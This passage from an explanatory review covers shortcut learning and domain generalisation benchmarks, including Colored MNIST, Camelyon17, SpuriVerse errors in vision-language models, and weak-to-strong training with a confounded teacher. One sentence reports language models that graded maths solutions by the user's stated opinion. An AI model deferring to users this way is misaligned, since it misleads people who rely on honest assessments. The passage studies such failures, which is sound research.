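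Results do not carry over reliably even between tests with the same kind of shift. IRM doubled standard training's accuracy on Colored MNIST but was less accurate than standard training on CelebA. Across all 16 methods, the rank correlation calculated from the published accuracies is −0.16 between Colored MNIST and CelebA, −0.13 between Colored MNIST and NICO, and 0.02 between CelebA and NICO. These weak correlations are partly due to chance, because the CelebA scores span only three points and have standard errors of up to 1.4. But the most accurate method on Colored MNIST still gave no improvement on CelebA. MMD's 50.7% on Colored MNIST is no better than guessing between two classes, and it beats standard training only because standard training relied on the colours, which were reversed in the test set.

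The general effect of confounding carries over better than the ranking of methods. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests models that learn to recognise a sound from one or five examples, with background noise as the misleading cue. Every method lost more accuracy when sound and background were more strongly linked, much as happens with images. The size of the effect is harder to predict. In Spawrious, changing which dog breeds were paired with which backgrounds moved accuracy by up to 25 points.

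### Whether the features or the classifier failed

Two models can fail the same test for different reasons, which is one explanation for why a remedy helps on one split and not on another. A network has a *feature extractor*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a *classifier*, usually the last layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues divide a model's test error between these two parts by training new classifiers on the model's unchanged features. The error rates below are invented.

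| Classifier and data | Error | Increase | What a large increase means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, training domains | 2% | 2 points | The model did not learn the training data. |
| New classifier trained on the test domains, tested there | 5% | 3 points | The features do not separate the classes in the test domains. |
| New classifier trained on both sets of domains, tested on the test domains | 12% | 7 points | The features separate the classes, but differently in each set. |
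| Original classifier, test domains | 40% | 28 points | A classifier that works everywhere exists, but training did not find it. |

In this example, most of the error comes from the classifier, so retraining the last layer on balanced data should help. If the second row had shown 35%, the features would need to change. A designer can run this analysis on a confounded split by training the new classifiers on some of the swapped recordings and measuring their errors on the rest. The new classifiers are trained on labelled test data, so their scores help diagnose the source of the error but don't count as results for the method.

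Galstyan and colleagues found different failures on two datasets. On a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain had its own colours for the digits, the features nearly always separated the digits within each domain. But the models usually misclassified more than 80% of images from unseen domains, because the features were arranged differently there or the classifier did not fit them. An exception was one method that penalises domain information in the features, which had 9% error on both training and unseen domains when the penalty was set to the right strength.

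The second dataset, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from five hospitals, with tumours equally common in each. Here the main problem with the better models was that their features did not separate tumour from healthy tissue well enough in unseen hospitals. This separation often got worse as training made the features more alike across hospitals.

A classifier trained on fixed features from a pretrained network had an error of 7.0% on the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the features fixed.

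In the same experiments, Galstyan and colleagues compared accuracy on two unseen domains over the course of training. On Colored MNIST, the correlation between the two accuracies ranged from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the method. On Camelyon17 there was practically no correlation, so a model's accuracy in one new hospital did not predict its accuracy in another.

### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

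*Accuracy on the line* is the pattern in which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the benchmarks, whereas some researchers take it as a sign that shortcuts rarely matter. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark *misspecified* if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test.

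Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, give a condition for a reliable test. Outside the training data, the misleading correlation has to be reversed or sufficiently weakened. A simplified example shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose a model follows the hospital on a share s of scans and is right on a share a of the rest. If a share r of the scans is aligned, its accuracy is

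s · r + (1 − s) · a.

Using the hospital more often therefore raises accuracy whenever r is greater than a. With a at 75%, the scores are:

| Scans on which the model follows the hospital | Training, 95% aligned | Test, 80% aligned | Test, 60% aligned | Test, 5% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 85% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 40% |
| All | 95% | 80% | 60% | 5% |

When 80% of the test scans are aligned, the link between hospital and label is weaker than in the training data, but the model that uses only the hospital still scores higher. At 60%, the order of the models reverses. A benchmark can therefore include a real change in this link and still favour a model that relies on the shortcut.

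Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined, and they recommend choosing benchmarks that don't show it. According to Stanford HAI, they also warn against averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide important differences.

A rising line is not conclusive, however, because it also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose every model predicts from the hospital alone on 20% of scans, but one is right on 60% of the rest and another on 90%. They score 67% and 91% when the link between hospital and label is the same as in training, and 49% and 73% when it is reversed. The second model scores higher on both tests, although relying on the shortcut lowers both models' accuracy by 18 points when the link is reversed. A better check is to compare models that differ mainly in how much they use the shortcut,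 such as the same network trained on data with and without the link.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up by Salaudeen and colleagues, introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for test examples on which the usual trend reverses. The subsets it found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, for example, models that diagnosed chest X-rays better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A benchmark that looks harmless on average may still contain a usable test for shortcuts. But a search for reversed trends can also pick up chance patterns, so it is important to confirm each subset on models not used in the search.

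Defenders of the usual benchmarks can reply that many of the shifts in them are real. Stanford HAI acknowledges in its account that relying on benchmarks works well most of the time. If models that are more accurate in the old hospitals are also more accurate in a new one, improving accuracy in the old hospitals is good advice for the new one, even though it doesn't settle whether the models rely on shortcuts.

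A hospital without labelled data cannot rely on software to detect when a model fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples, using signals such as how often several models agree. The predictions failed on datasets with a strong link between class and attribute. They did much better within single classes of the image collection PACS, where no such link can exist, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The datasets also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that such predictions are least reliable when a shortcut has stopped working.

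### Shortcuts that nobody built in

*Vision-language models* answer questions about images after training on huge web collections. Nobody can list every misleading correlation in those collections, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In a typical case, an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is visible.

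To check each case, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if removing the cue raised accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 cases.

The check adds causal evidence that natural errors normally lack, but it is fairly lenient. If a cue had no effect and each model was right half the time, a single model would show a 30-point gain in 13% of cases, and at least one of three models would do so in about 35%, assuming independent answers. The actual pass rate was 64%, so many of the cues probably matter, but some of the 124 may have passed by chance.

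The researchers tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of them.

| Model | Original images with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
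| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's low score on the original images is unsurprising, because the researchers chose questions it had already got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, and they were all below chance too, so the same images misled models from different companies. The gap between scores on these questions and on ordinary ones may overstate the effect of the cues, because the selected questions could be harder for other reasons. Comparing scores on the generated images with and without the cue would be fairer, but the results table omits scores for the images without it.

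#### Training on other shortcuts

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to avoid shortcuts in general. They fine-tuned two models on some of the cases and tested them on types of cue absent from the fine-tuning data. Each entry gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.2 11B, then Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Fine-tuning data | Original images with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
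| None | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
| Original images with cues | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

This is the most encouraging evidence that resistance to one set of shortcuts can carry over to others. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend more to the whole scene. But in every fine-tuning image with a cue, the cue points to a wrong answer, so a model could instead learn to reject the most obvious answer. That would raise its score on unseen cues but lower it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

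The losses of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions fit this explanation, but they also fit Yang and colleagues' view that models need shortcuts for some of their usual performance. Fine-tuning and testing on matched images with and without each cue would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Telling GPT-4o in the prompt to look for misleading features and ignore them also raised its score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%.

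#### What each kind of test can show

The 124 cases make up only 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors. This share is not an estimate of how often shortcuts cause errors, because the selection kept only cases that GPT-4o, the reviewers and the image test all confirmed. *MVI-Bench* (2025), which pairs normal images with misleading ones, also contains very few shortcut cases, but it notes that even rare links can add up in training sets of millions or billions of images.

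Errors in natural data show that a shortcut affects questions people actually ask, which tests with pasted backgrounds cannot show. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS as evidence that large accuracy gaps remain under natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. But natural errors rarely have one clear cause, and a search that starts from errors misses cases where a shortcut gives the right answer. *SPELUNKA* (2026) tries to find and name misleading associations in vision-language models without first choosing a classification task, and calls finding them an ongoing challenge.

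In a built split, the designer knows the cue and can remove the link while keeping everything else the same, which makes it possible to say why a model failed. For example, Matton and colleagues' language models graded maths solutions by the user's opinion after fine-tuning on data with a 95% link, but not after training on balanced data. The drawback is that the designer chose the cue, its strength and usually a narrow task. As a compromise, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for *natural interventions*, such as a pandemic, that change a link in real data.

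The two kinds of test work best together. A hospital network could look through its model's real errors for a suspicious cue, build a split to test whether the cue causes the errors, and then check whether the corrected model does better on new patients. A pretrained model's success on the split may still reflect what its pretraining data contained, as CLIP's results on sketches did.

### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

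Researchers can also use built splits to study questions for which natural data offer too little control, including one from AI alignment. If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, they may have to learn from flawed human judgements. Researchers study this by having a weak model, the *teacher*, label data for a stronger one, the *student*. The student is often more accurate than its teacher after training, which is known as *weak-to-strong generalisation*. Liu and colleagues examined whether this still happens when the teacher has learned a shortcut.

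Let l be the share of conflicting examples in the teacher's training data, u the share in the data it labels for the student, and t the share in the test. In their theoretical model, with plenty of data for the student and two models that represent the shortcut in unrelated ways, the errors are proportional to

teacher: k + m(t − l)²

student: 1 + m(u − l)².

Here k is at least 2 and grows with the number of shortcut features the teacher uses, and m measures how clearly those features separate aligned from conflicting examples. The table uses k = 2, m = 20 and a balanced test set (t = 0.5).

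| Conflicting share, teacher's data | Conflicting share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The second row is surprising because balanced data usually helps against shortcuts. Here, the labels come from a teacher that does worst on conflicting examples, and a balanced set contains more of them. In the third row, the student does worse than its teacher.

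Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, Biased FFHQ and two other image collections. When the teacher had learned from confounded data, the student's advantage was largest if the student's data were equally confounded, and it shrank as those data became more balanced. A larger share of conflicting examples helped the student when the teacher had learned from balanced data.

They also tried retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher less severely. This method needs no group labels and improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training. With a confounded teacher and balanced student data, part of the benefit came from dropping many of the conflicting examples, which the teacher was most likely to have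 mislabelled.

These results show that a student can overcome some of its teacher's reliance on a shortcut, but they depend on the features the student already has. The theory assumes that these features partly separate the object from the shortcut, and the experiments trained only the last layer of each pretrained image model on the labels. A language model that updates all its weights could instead learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. Testing this would require a split built from human judgements with a known bias.
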